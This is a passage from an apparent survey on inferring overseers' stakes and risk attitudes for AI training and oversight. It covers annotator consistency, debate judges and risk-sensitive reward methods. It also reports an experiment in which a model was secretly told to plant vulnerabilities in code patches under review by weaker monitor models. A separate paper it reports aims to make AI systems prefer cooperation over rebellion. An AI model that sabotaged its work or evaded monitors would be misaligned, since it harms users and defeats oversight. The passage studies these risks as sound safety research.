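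The ratio may therefore separate people who condemn whole topics from people who distinguish between cases. That would also explain why a higher ratio went with more permissive judgments (the correlation with the average harm score was −0.65). Ghafouri and colleagues take this correlation as evidence that inconsistency has a direction, unlike ordinary noise, but it is at least as good a reason to suspect that the filter selects people by their point of view.

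Filtering out overseers can reverse a label. Suppose six of ten overseers consider a prompt harmless and four consider it harmful. If a filter excludes four of the six, the verdict becomes "harmful" by four votes to two. This corrects the label if those four were guessing, but if they had thought about the prompt and disagreed, the developer has removed a majority view. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, politics, income and similar traits explained little or none of the difference in people's ratios, so the filter probably doesn't disproportionately exclude an obvious demographic group. It could still exclude people for their opinions about harm. The researchers leave open whether filtering improves a reward model.

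Repeating identical items is a fairer test, because a permissive overseer with settled views would pass it. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. For 10,000 labels at $0.50 each, repeating 5% would add $250 to a budget of $5,000. The researchers consider 15 to 20 repeats per person enough, but if someone agrees with herself on 16 of 20, her true rate of self-agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to over 90%. Twenty repeats are therefore enough to catch people who answer at random, but not to rank the rest by consistency.

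### Changing how people answer

The opposite remedy keeps the overseers but changes how they answer, so that their choices fit the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried this with a simulated delivery task in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. A van loses a point for most moves, gains a point for a coin, and gains 50 for reaching its destination. The researchers taught participants these rewards, then asked them to compare short paths, most of them three moves long.

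One group of participants was meant to judge each path by the total reward collected on it, and another by regret, its shortfall from optimal driving. A control group received no such guidance. The researchers tried three interventions:

- They displayed each path's total reward or regret next to it. This is impossible in practice, because a developer who knew the true reward wouldn't need to learn it.
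- They taught people to calculate one of the two quantities, explained how to choose by it, and let them practise with feedback.
- They changed only the question. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", people read either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The table shows how often people's choices matched the rule the researchers were aiming for.

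| Intervention | Intended rule | Control group | Intervention group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the quantity | Total reward | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Display the quantity | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Teach the rule | Total reward | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Teach the rule | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Teach the rule, then switch to a new game | Total reward | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Teach the rule, then switch to a new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
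| Change the question | Total reward | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Change the question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Displaying and teaching worked for both rules, regret and total reward, in the original game. The lesson about regret did not carry over to a new game with a spaceship, perhaps because regret is tiring to calculate. Participants taught to use regret found it harder to focus than those taught to use total reward. Rewording the question helped only with total reward. In another version of the task, where tunnels led to random places, a question meant to favour a third rule moved answers towards regret instead.

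The first intervention had about 40 people in each group, but the others had only nine or ten. The statistical tests treat each comparison as a separate observation, although dozens came from the same person, so they probably overstate the certainty of the results. The researchers also excluded 33 of the 60 people who took part in the main question experiment, mostly because they hadn't understood the task or weren't paying attention.

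In most cases, rewards learned from the altered answers led to near-optimal driving more often than rewards learned from the control group's answers. An exception was teaching people to use total reward in the original game, where the learned rewards performed poorly even though people's answers fitted the model much better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to an identifiability problem, in which the model leaves out something that training needs. Adding the same amount to the reward for every move doesn't change how two three-move paths compare, but it can make driving around forever more attractive than making the delivery.

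### Clarifying a preference or manufacturing one

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues want to change how people turn their rewards into answers without changing the rewards themselves. That description seems fair when the original question is ambiguous. Someone who reads "Which path do you prefer?" has to guess whether to judge what the van has collected or how well it is driving. With a more specific question, she knows which one the developer means and still answers from her own values.

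The training comes closer to creating a preference. After the training, the researchers asked one group "which path has the highest score so far?", which people could answer by adding up the rewards they had learned. When asked how often they agreed that the path with the higher score was better, these participants averaged 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 7. Participants taught to use regret averaged 6.3 for their own rule. Yet both groups followed their rule about 75% of the time. People will evidently apply a rule they only partly agree with, and the resulting labels don't show whether they endorse it.

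Whether this matters depends on what the developer wants to learn. Take Carol, who asks for backups even at a 1% risk because she gives small probabilities extra weight. If a developer trains her to multiply each loss by its stated probability, she will ask for backups only when the risk is at least 10%. Inverse decision theory will then correctly infer that she considers the loss as bad as 10 delays, so the training makes her stakes clearer. But a developer who used the same answers to learn her risk attitude would wrongly conclude that she is risk-neutral, because her answers follow the rule she was taught.

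The developer could ask both ways. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting several sets of answers, each designed for a different model, because each can contain information the others lack. In their example, answers based on total reward show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while answers based on regret show that buying the ticket was a mistake. Carol could estimate losses under one set of instructions and approve or refuse migrations under another.

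It would also help to show an overseer her inconsistency and let her decide what to do about it. Someone who has made the Allais choices could look at the table of tickets and see that, within each pair, 89 of the tickets pay the same whichever option she picks. If she then changes one of her answers, the revised pair is probably a better guide to what she wants. If she understands the argument and keeps both answers, training her to obey the independence axiom would produce labels that fit expected utility but misdescribe her preferences. The explanation must not hint at a right answer, or she may change her choice to please the person asking.

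### Is there a preference to find?

All these remedies assume that an overseer has a preference before being asked about it. Lambert and colleagues trace the assumption that human preferences exist to early philosophical discussions such as Aristotle's *Topics*, and note that some behavioural economists reject it. These economists regard preferences as an indirect way of capturing psychological dispositions, perceived norms and legal constraints.

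Ghafouri and colleagues draw on a similar tradition in psychology and survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Slovic later argued that people don't have a complete ranking of options in their heads, but build preferences when someone asks, using whatever considerations seem relevant. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that in many areas people have no preference until they are asked. If so, a reward model trained on people's answers partly learns how the developer asked.

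The paper's own data suggest a more moderate conclusion. When two prompts clearly differed in harmfulness, the milder one was more than 15 points above the other in only 8% of scores. 89% of people scored two innocuous questions about the education of bank executives within 15 points of each other. The paper also accepts that some preferences are genuine and lists signs of them: they last over time, survive rewording, predict what people do, and fit with those people's related attitudes.

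Even a constructed preference can have a stable part. The political scientist John Zaller proposed that people hold many considerations about a topic and sample from them when they answer, so their answers vary even if the considerations don't. If an overseer picks A over B in 75% of contexts, a developer can reasonably treat this as a weak preference for A. Ghafouri and colleagues agree, but point out that the same percentage could come from someone who has no preference or who responds to irrelevant wording. To distinguish these cases, the developer has to vary the wording deliberately and record it with each answer.

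Suppose an overseer sees a screen showing the chance of losing the data and asks for backups when that risk is at least 4%. When the screen shows the chance of keeping the data instead, she asks for backups only when the risk of loss is at least 8%. The data is worth 25 delays to her under the first wording and 12.5 under the second. There is no reason to treat one figure rather than the other as her real valuation, but both rule out values as low as 2 delays or as high as 2,000. Other wordings might widen the range, and she might narrow it if the developer showed her both screens and asked which she would rather use to decide.

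## Putting inferred stakes and risk attitudes to use in training and oversight

Developers can use an overseer's inferred stakes and risk attitude to decide when to send an action to a human, how much weight to give a human judge's verdict, and what objective to maximise in training. The first of these is the easiest to work out because it needs only a few numbers.

### When to ask the overseer

Suppose a backup takes two hours, and the overseer's past decisions imply that losing the data is as bad as 20 such delays, or 40 hours. The agent can migrate the data at once, back it up first, or ask her to spend 15 minutes inspecting the migration. If she finds a fault, she asks for the backup.

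Let q be the probability that migrating at once would lose the data, L the loss, B the cost of the backup and R the cost of the review. Let s be the share of dangerous migrations that she recognises, and assume that she never stops a safe one. The average costs are:

- Migrate at once: qL
- Back up: B
- Ask: R + q(sB + (1 − s)L)

If she recognises 80% of dangerous migrations and the risk is 5%, migrating at once and backing up both cost 2 hours on average. Asking costs 0.25 + 0.05 × 9.6 = 0.73 hours, so the agent should ask. More generally, asking is the cheapest option when

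R / (s(L − B)) < q < (B − R) / (sB + (1 − s)L)

The table shows this range for her and for Beth, who considers the loss as bad as 400 delays.

| Loss | Share of dangerous migrations recognised | Ask when the risk is between |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 100% | 0.7% and 88% |
| 40 hours | 80% | 0.8% and 18% |
| 800 hours (Beth) | 100% | 0.03% and 88% |
| 800 hours (Beth) | 80% | 0.04% and 1.1% |

If the risk is below the range, a review isn't worth the effort, and if it is above, the agent should make the backup without asking. When the stakes are higher, the agent should start asking at a lower risk, but it should also stop relying on a fallible reviewer at a lower risk. If Beth misses one in five dangerous migrations, for example, the agent should not rely on her approval when the risk is 2%.

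The review cost isn't fixed either. An overseer who gets a hundred requests a day will probably inspect each one less carefully, which lowers s. If the agent is meant to copy Carol's risk attitude, it has to use her decision weights instead of the probabilities. She treats a 1% risk as if it were 12%, so the agent would ask her much sooner.

### How much a judge's verdict should count

In debate, a proposed oversight method, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human judge decides which side is right. A developer who trains on the judge's verdicts needs to know how much evidence each verdict provides, which depends on the judge's skill and caution.

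Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, separates the two. Suppose judges mark the claims in a debate that they consider misleading. A judge's hit rate is the share of misleading claims she marks, and her false alarm rate is the share of honest claims she marks. Her sensitivity is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z(p) is the value at which the cumulative normal distribution equals p. The next table compares two invented judges.

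| Judge | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | Odds that a claim is misleading if she marks it | Odds if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Julia | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 4 times as high | A quarter as high |
| Karen | 95% | 50% | 1.64 | 1.9 times as high | A tenth as high |

Julia and Karen are about equally good at telling misleading claims from honest ones, but Karen flags a claim as misleading on weaker suspicion, perhaps because she thinks missing a misleading claim is much worse than a false alarm. If 10% of claims are misleading, a claim that Julia flags has a 31% chance of being misleading, while one that Karen flags has only a 17% chance. A claim that Karen lets pass has a 1.1% chance of being misleading, compared with 2.7% for Julia. A developer should therefore give more weight to Karen's approvals than to Julia's, and less weight to Karen's objections.

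Under proposals to model judges in this way, judges would rate each claim and state their confidence before choosing a winner. Another model, trained on data from psychological experiments, would flag claims likely to exploit human biases, and the judge would either see a warning or not see the claim. Deciding what counts as exploitation is difficult, because an argument that dwells on a possible loss might exploit the judge's loss aversion or remind her of something she cares about.

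### Why a step-by-step reward can't hold a risk attitude

Stakes fit easily into the training objective because they determine how far apart the scores of good and bad results should be. Risk attitude is harder to include because reinforcement learning normally gives a reward after each step and maximises the average total. The reward is usually Markov, meaning it depends only on the current situation, the action and the next situation.

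Suppose an overseer's disutility is the square of the week's total downtime in hours. On Tuesday, the agent can choose 6 hours of downtime for certain, or an even chance of none or 10 hours. The better choice depends on how much downtime there was on Monday.

| Downtime on Monday | Disutility of a sure 6 hours | Average disutility of the gamble | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6² = 36 | (0² + 10²) / 2 = 50 | Sure 6 hours |
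| 20 hours | 26² = 676 | (20² + 30²) / 2 = 650 | Gamble |

If the description of Tuesday's situation doesn't include Monday's downtime, a Markov reward has to rank the two options the same way in both rows. The developer can solve this by adding the running total of downtime to the description. The penalty for each step is then the square of the new total minus the square of the old one. With 20 hours of downtime on Monday and 6 on Tuesday, the penalties are 400 and 276, which add up to the required 676.

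This works for any overseer who maximises the expected utility of the total. It doesn't work for Carol, because her preferences violate the independence axiom, and maximising an average of rewards always satisfies it. Raising the penalty for losing the data from 100 to 400 points would match her treatment of a 5% risk, which she counts as 20 points. But it would subtract only 4 points for a 1% risk, which she counts as 12. The developer could instead subtract 12 points whenever the agent takes a 1% risk, but the penalties for ten such risks would then total 120 points, more than the 100 she would lose if the data were certain to disappear.

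In separate work, Skalse and Abate concluded that Markov rewards cannot represent most risk-sensitive tasks. The main alternative is to apply a risk measure, such as conditional value-at-risk, to the distribution of total results. With conditional value-at-risk, training improves the average of the worst results rather than the average of all results.

Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) do something similar for language models in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*. They start from a method that trains a policy to win pairwise comparisons against rival answers, normally by maximising its average chance of winning. Suppose one answer has a 50% chance against every rival, while another always beats half of them and loses to the rest. Both average 50%, but if only the worst half of each answer's match-ups count, the first still scores 50% and the second scores zero.

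Horwitz and colleagues replace the average with a convex risk measure. Convex measures are a wider class than coherent ones because doubling the costs need not exactly double the risk. They report consistent improvements in safety and no statistically significant fall in how often people preferred the trained policy. However, the developer chooses the risk measure, and the uncertainty is about which rival answer appears. The method could incorporate an overseer's risk attitude, but someone would still have to measure it.

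### Caution about outcomes and caution about the reward model

An overseer's risk attitude is relevant when an agent knows exactly how bad she considers the loss of her data, but not whether a migration will cause it. It is less relevant when the agent doesn't know whether she considers the loss as bad as 20 delays or 400, because how she treats risks to a database isn't evidence of how cautious we should be about having misunderstood her. This second uncertainty comes from the reward model, and asking her more questions would reduce it.

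Most methods handle this second uncertainty by picking any reward function that fits the data and treating it as correct. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) instead proposes keeping all the reward functions that fit and choosing the decision whose greatest possible loss under any of them is smallest.

Anna and Beth both asked for a backup at a 5% risk, so an agent that sees only that choice can't tell which of them made it. Suppose the agent now faces a 1% risk. A backup is 1 point worse than migrating for Anna but 30 points better for Beth. Under the worst-case rule, the agent therefore chooses the backup, which loses at most 1 point. Lazzati and Metelli call this remaining worst-case loss the "uninformativeness" of the data for the task. If it is too high, the developer has to collect more feedback or accept a weaker guarantee.

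The result depends on how we scale the candidates' points. If we set the loss of the data at 1 for both women, an unnecessary backup is a loss of 0.01 for Anna and migrating is a loss of 0.0075 for Beth, so the rule now recommends migrating. Lazzati and Metelli restrict every step's reward to between 0 and 1, which prevents unlimited values but doesn't establish that a loss of 1 is equally bad for Anna and Beth. Worst-case choice requires a common scale, and comparisons between answers don't provide one.

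The rule can also be very cautious, because it gives a far-fetched reward function as much weight as a likely one. Lazzati and Metelli adopt it because they assume no probabilities over the candidate reward functions. A developer who had such probabilities could use them to average over the candidates instead.

### Choosing answers that fewer people dislike

Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, distinguish between uncertainty about an answer's average rating and variation in the ratings themselves. Their method doesn't retrain the language model. It generates several answers to a prompt, collects several ratings of each, and selects the answer with the highest entropic value:

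V = −(1/β) ln(average of e^(−β × rating))

In this formula, β controls how cautious the method is. Suppose four people all rate one answer 8, and rate another 10, 10, 10 and 3. The second answer has the higher average, 8.25, but with β = 0.1 its entropic value is 7.74, which is below the first answer's 8, so the method selects the first. The difference between 8.25 and 7.74 is the second answer's risk premium, and one version of the method limits this premium.

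Unlike a penalty for uncertainty about the average rating, the risk premium doesn't disappear as more people rate the answer. The uncertainty penalty is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of ratings. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 2 and we subtract two standard errors, this penalty is 2 points with four ratings and 0.4 with a hundred.

Selecting by entropic value is equivalent to maximising expected utility with constant absolute risk aversion, where β is the coefficient. But Zou and colleagues tune β on a development set rather than inferring it from anyone's choices between gambles. The "risk" is also mostly disagreement between people. In the example, one person in four dislikes the answer, which is different from each person facing a 25% chance of an answer worth 3. Choosing β therefore means deciding how much to sacrifice for that one person, which is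 partly a question of fairness.

In the main test, one group of people rated the candidate answers and another group rated the answers that each method selected. The table compares picking the answer with the highest average with the most successful version of DARC, which takes all answers close to the highest entropic value and selects the one with the least disagreement.

| Measure | Highest average | DARC |
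|---|---|---|
| Average human rating | 7.56 | 8.08 |
| Disagreement (standard deviation) | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Average for the worst 10% of prompts | 6.73 | 7.62 |

DARC helped most where people disagreed most. On the 20% of prompts with the least disagreement, its answer was better in 11% of cases, worse in 9% and tied in the rest. On the 20% with the most disagreement, it was better in 51% and worse in 4%.

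Surprisingly, a cautious rule also raised the average rating, possibly because picking the highest average favours answers that a few raters happened to overrate, and penalising spread in the ratings avoids some of them. If so, part of the gain comes from caution about the estimates rather than respect for people who disagree.

Developers rarely have several ratings for every answer, so Zou and colleagues estimate disagreement by rewording each answer slightly and measuring how much a reward model's score changes. Of the 100 prompts where scores changed most, 64 were also among the 100 with the most human disagreement, compared with 20 expected by chance. The method is therefore useful for finding disputed prompts, although sensitivity to wording is a flaw in the reward model.

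They also combine three reward models to avoid relying on one, with extra weight on whichever gives an answer the lowest value. By the combined scores, the selected answer was better than the baseline's on 296 of 500 prompts and worse on 36. This is weaker evidence than the human ratings because reward models also did the scoring.

### Keeping failures to a chosen rate

Instead of measuring anyone's risk attitude, Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust an agent's caution according to how often it causes harm. The agent gives each possible action a a utility U(a), and several reviewers, usually smaller AI models, score it too. The system then picks the action with the highest value of

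U(a) − λΔ(a)

Δ(a) is the sum of the differences between each reviewer's score for the action and its score for a safe fallback, such as deferring to a human. The penalty weight λ sets the degree of caution, and it changes after every action:

new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α)

The loss ℓ is 1 if the action was harmful and 0 if it was not, α is the target rate of harm, and η is the step size. With a target of 5% and a step size of 0.3, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015, so it takes 19 harmless actions to undo the effect of one harmful one.

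Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of harm will not exceed the target, even if an adversary chooses the situations. They assume that the fallback never causes harm, that the reviewers' scores always distinguish the fallback from the other actions, and that the system learns after each action whether harm occurred.

The researchers tested the method on 300 real software issues. For each issue, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches with different amounts of effort, and the low-effort patch was the fallback. Half the time, on average, the researchers secretly told Sonnet to plant a vulnerability in the high-effort patch. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed each patch alongside four random files from the project.

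| Rule | Issues where the chosen patch had a planted vulnerability | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the low-effort patch | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the high-effort patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The actual rates of ethical violations stayed close to the targets in a text adventure game where players can lie, steal or hurt others to get ahead. They were 6.2%, 10.9% and 12.7% for targets of 5%, 10% and 15%. At the 15% target, the agent scored about as well as an unconstrained one, which had a violation rate of 21.5%.

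A reliable rate is valuable, but the method doesn't determine which rate to aim for. In the software test, moving from the fallback to the 5% target solved 2.3 more issues per hundred and let through 5 vulnerabilities. An overseer who thinks a planted vulnerability does at least as much harm as a solved issue does good would reject every row except the first. Her inferred stakes could therefore be used to set α, or to show that no available target is worthwhile.

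Two further problems affect high-stakes decisions. The penalty applies to any difference from the fallback, even when reviewers consider the agent's action safer. And λ rises only after a failure, so the method can't learn to avoid a disaster that must not happen even once. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that it is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes and recommend monitoring individual actions as well.

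### Copy the overseer, correct her or default to caution

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two ways to think about an AI agent. A "proxy agent" represents its user and should copy her risk attitude. An "off-the-shelf tool" is meant to produce good outcomes, so its developers should set its risk attitude or keep it within narrow limits. They compare this to how a personal assistant works out with the client how to act, whereas a lawyer must also follow professional standards.

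The overseer who overweights small probabilities considers the loss as bad as 7 delays and makes backups when the risk is 5% or higher. An agent that copies her does the same, while one that corrects for her overweighting makes backups only when the risk is about 14% or higher.

A developer can also count her caution twice. The figure of 20 delays was inferred by assuming expected utility, so it already includes her caution about small probabilities. If the agent also applies her probability weights, it requires backups at risks as low as 0.24%. Developers should therefore record the risk attitude they assumed alongside any loss they infer.

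Copying the overseer's risk attitude seems most appropriate when she bears the consequences herself. If the database holds other people's medical records, copying a bold overseer exposes those patients to risks they might refuse. Correcting her risk attitude towards expected utility does not solve this, since the patients may be more cautious than expected utility requires.

The philosopher Lara Buchak has proposed that when we decide on behalf of someone else, we should use their risk attitude if we know it, and otherwise assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. The idea is that we shouldn't expose people to risks they could reasonably reject.

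The main objection is that caution burdens the people it is meant to protect. Suppose reasonable overseers consider losing the data as bad as anywhere from 7 to 100 delays, and the agent has 1,000 migrations to do, each with a 3% risk of loss. Under Buchak's principle, the agent makes a backup each time, causing 1,000 delays. For an overseer at 7, migrating at once would on average have been only as bad as 210 delays, so the cautious default is worse by the equivalent of 790 delays. For an overseer at 100, migrating at once would have been as bad as 3,000 delays, so the default is better by the equivalent of 2,000. If a delay matters equally to everyone and every overseer is at either 7 or 100, the default does better on average only if at least 28% of them are at 100.

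It may also be unclear which option is cautious. For example, delaying a security update to make a backup leaves the database open to attack for longer. Buchak's principle seems reasonable for a new overseer when the possible harm is serious and delaying would do little harm. It becomes harder to defend as decisions accumulate, because by then the developer could have asked her.

### Are loss aversion and probability weighting values or errors?

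Whether to correct an overseer depends on whether her risk attitude is part of what she values. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that it can be hard to tell whether people treat small probabilities differently because of their attitude to risk or because they reason badly about probabilities. Buchak argues that a person can rationally give the worst outcomes more weight than their probabilities. On her view, departing from expected utility does not by itself show that the overseer has made a mistake.

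As with the Allais choices, a developer could show Carol the cumulative results of her policy and let her reconsider. Over 1,000 migrations, each with a 1% risk of losing a database, she would lose 10,000 points to delays if she always made backups. If she always migrated at once, she would lose about ten databases, for a total loss of 1,000 points. If she changes her mind after seeing this, the overweighting was probably an error. If she says she would be fired for a single loss, the developer has underestimated her stakes. If she accepts all the figures and still wants the backups, the developer has good reason to treat her caution as a real preference.

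Overweighting small chances is harder to defend for gains. Under Prelec's formula, an overseer who values every hour equally would give up a sure saving of almost 8 hours for a 1% chance of saving 100. An agent that made this trade a hundred times would give up nearly 800 hours to save about 100, which few overseers would want.

Loss aversion is more plausibly a value, since losing data that people rely on disrupts their work in a way that never having had it would not. But this harm can be included in the outcome itself. Some of the overseer's loss aversion changes when a screen describes the same plan differently. That part is unlikely to be a value, and copying it would let whoever writes the screen influence the agent. Developers could reasonably correct the attitudes that depend on wording or that she rejects on reflection, and copy the rest.

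### Do trained models take on the attitude?

Even if a developer knows which risk attitude an agent should have, training may not produce it. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) tried to give six language models the risk attitudes implied by six preset utility functions. Training the models on choices between lotteries helped, but showing them up to 40 example choices in the prompt didn't. After training with DPO, the models matched 85% to 98% of held-out choices, close to the 94% to nearly 100% for the utility functions themselves.

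The new attitude spread only partly beyond lotteries. On a questionnaire about risk-taking, the trained models differed most on financial questions and much less on health, ethics, recreation and social life. Training a model to adopt the risk attitude of someone who oversees database migrations may therefore require examples from her own work. The target functions also used standard parameter values from economics, so the experiment shows that models can learn a risk attitude but not that they can learn a particular person's.

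*Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Liu, Yang and Tam, 2025) tried to match risk attitudes to individuals, using 400 invented personas rather than real people. A language model classified each persona as risk-seeking, neutral or averse, and was then trained with DPO to prefer statements that fitted the label. The labels were crude. Llama 3, one of the two models tested, classed 94.5% of the women as risk-averse but only 24.5% of the men.

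After training, the models' choices between gambles moved in the intended direction, but often only slightly. For new personas described as averse to risk in both gains and losses, Llama's loss-aversion coefficient rose from 0.32 to 0.55. Because the coefficient was still below 1, Llama gave losses less weight than gains, whereas the median for Tversky and Kahneman's subjects was 2.25. The exponent for gains fell only from 1.220 to 1.212 and so stayed above 1, which indicates risk seeking.

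*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (2026) tests whether a risk attitude learned at low stakes carries over to high stakes, where nobody can safely train. The paper has a different purpose, which is to make AI systems themselves risk-averse about resources, so that a system with bad goals would rather cooperate for a modest reward than gamble on a rebellion. The researchers trained the language model Qwen3-8B to choose cautiously between low-stakes gambles, then gave it choices with astronomically large payoffs.

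Before training, the model chose the safe "Cooperate" option in 2.45% of the high-stakes cases. After training, it did so in about 65% with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model directly on example answers, 67% with a variant called tie training, and 46% with DPO. The effect partly carried over to other goods, such as computing time and lives saved. This is a large change given that the stakes differed by up to 98 orders of magnitude, but even the best version took the risky option about a third of the time.

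A reward model trained in the same project ranked risk-averse reasoning above both risk-neutral and excessively cautious reasoning in every test pair. Recognising the right attitude in a pair of answers is easier than acting on it, so a developer who checks only the reward model could be far too confident about the agent. If the agent is meant to copy a human overseer, her attitude at high stakes is usually extrapolated from smaller gambles, and any error in that estimate adds to the agent's failure to generalise.
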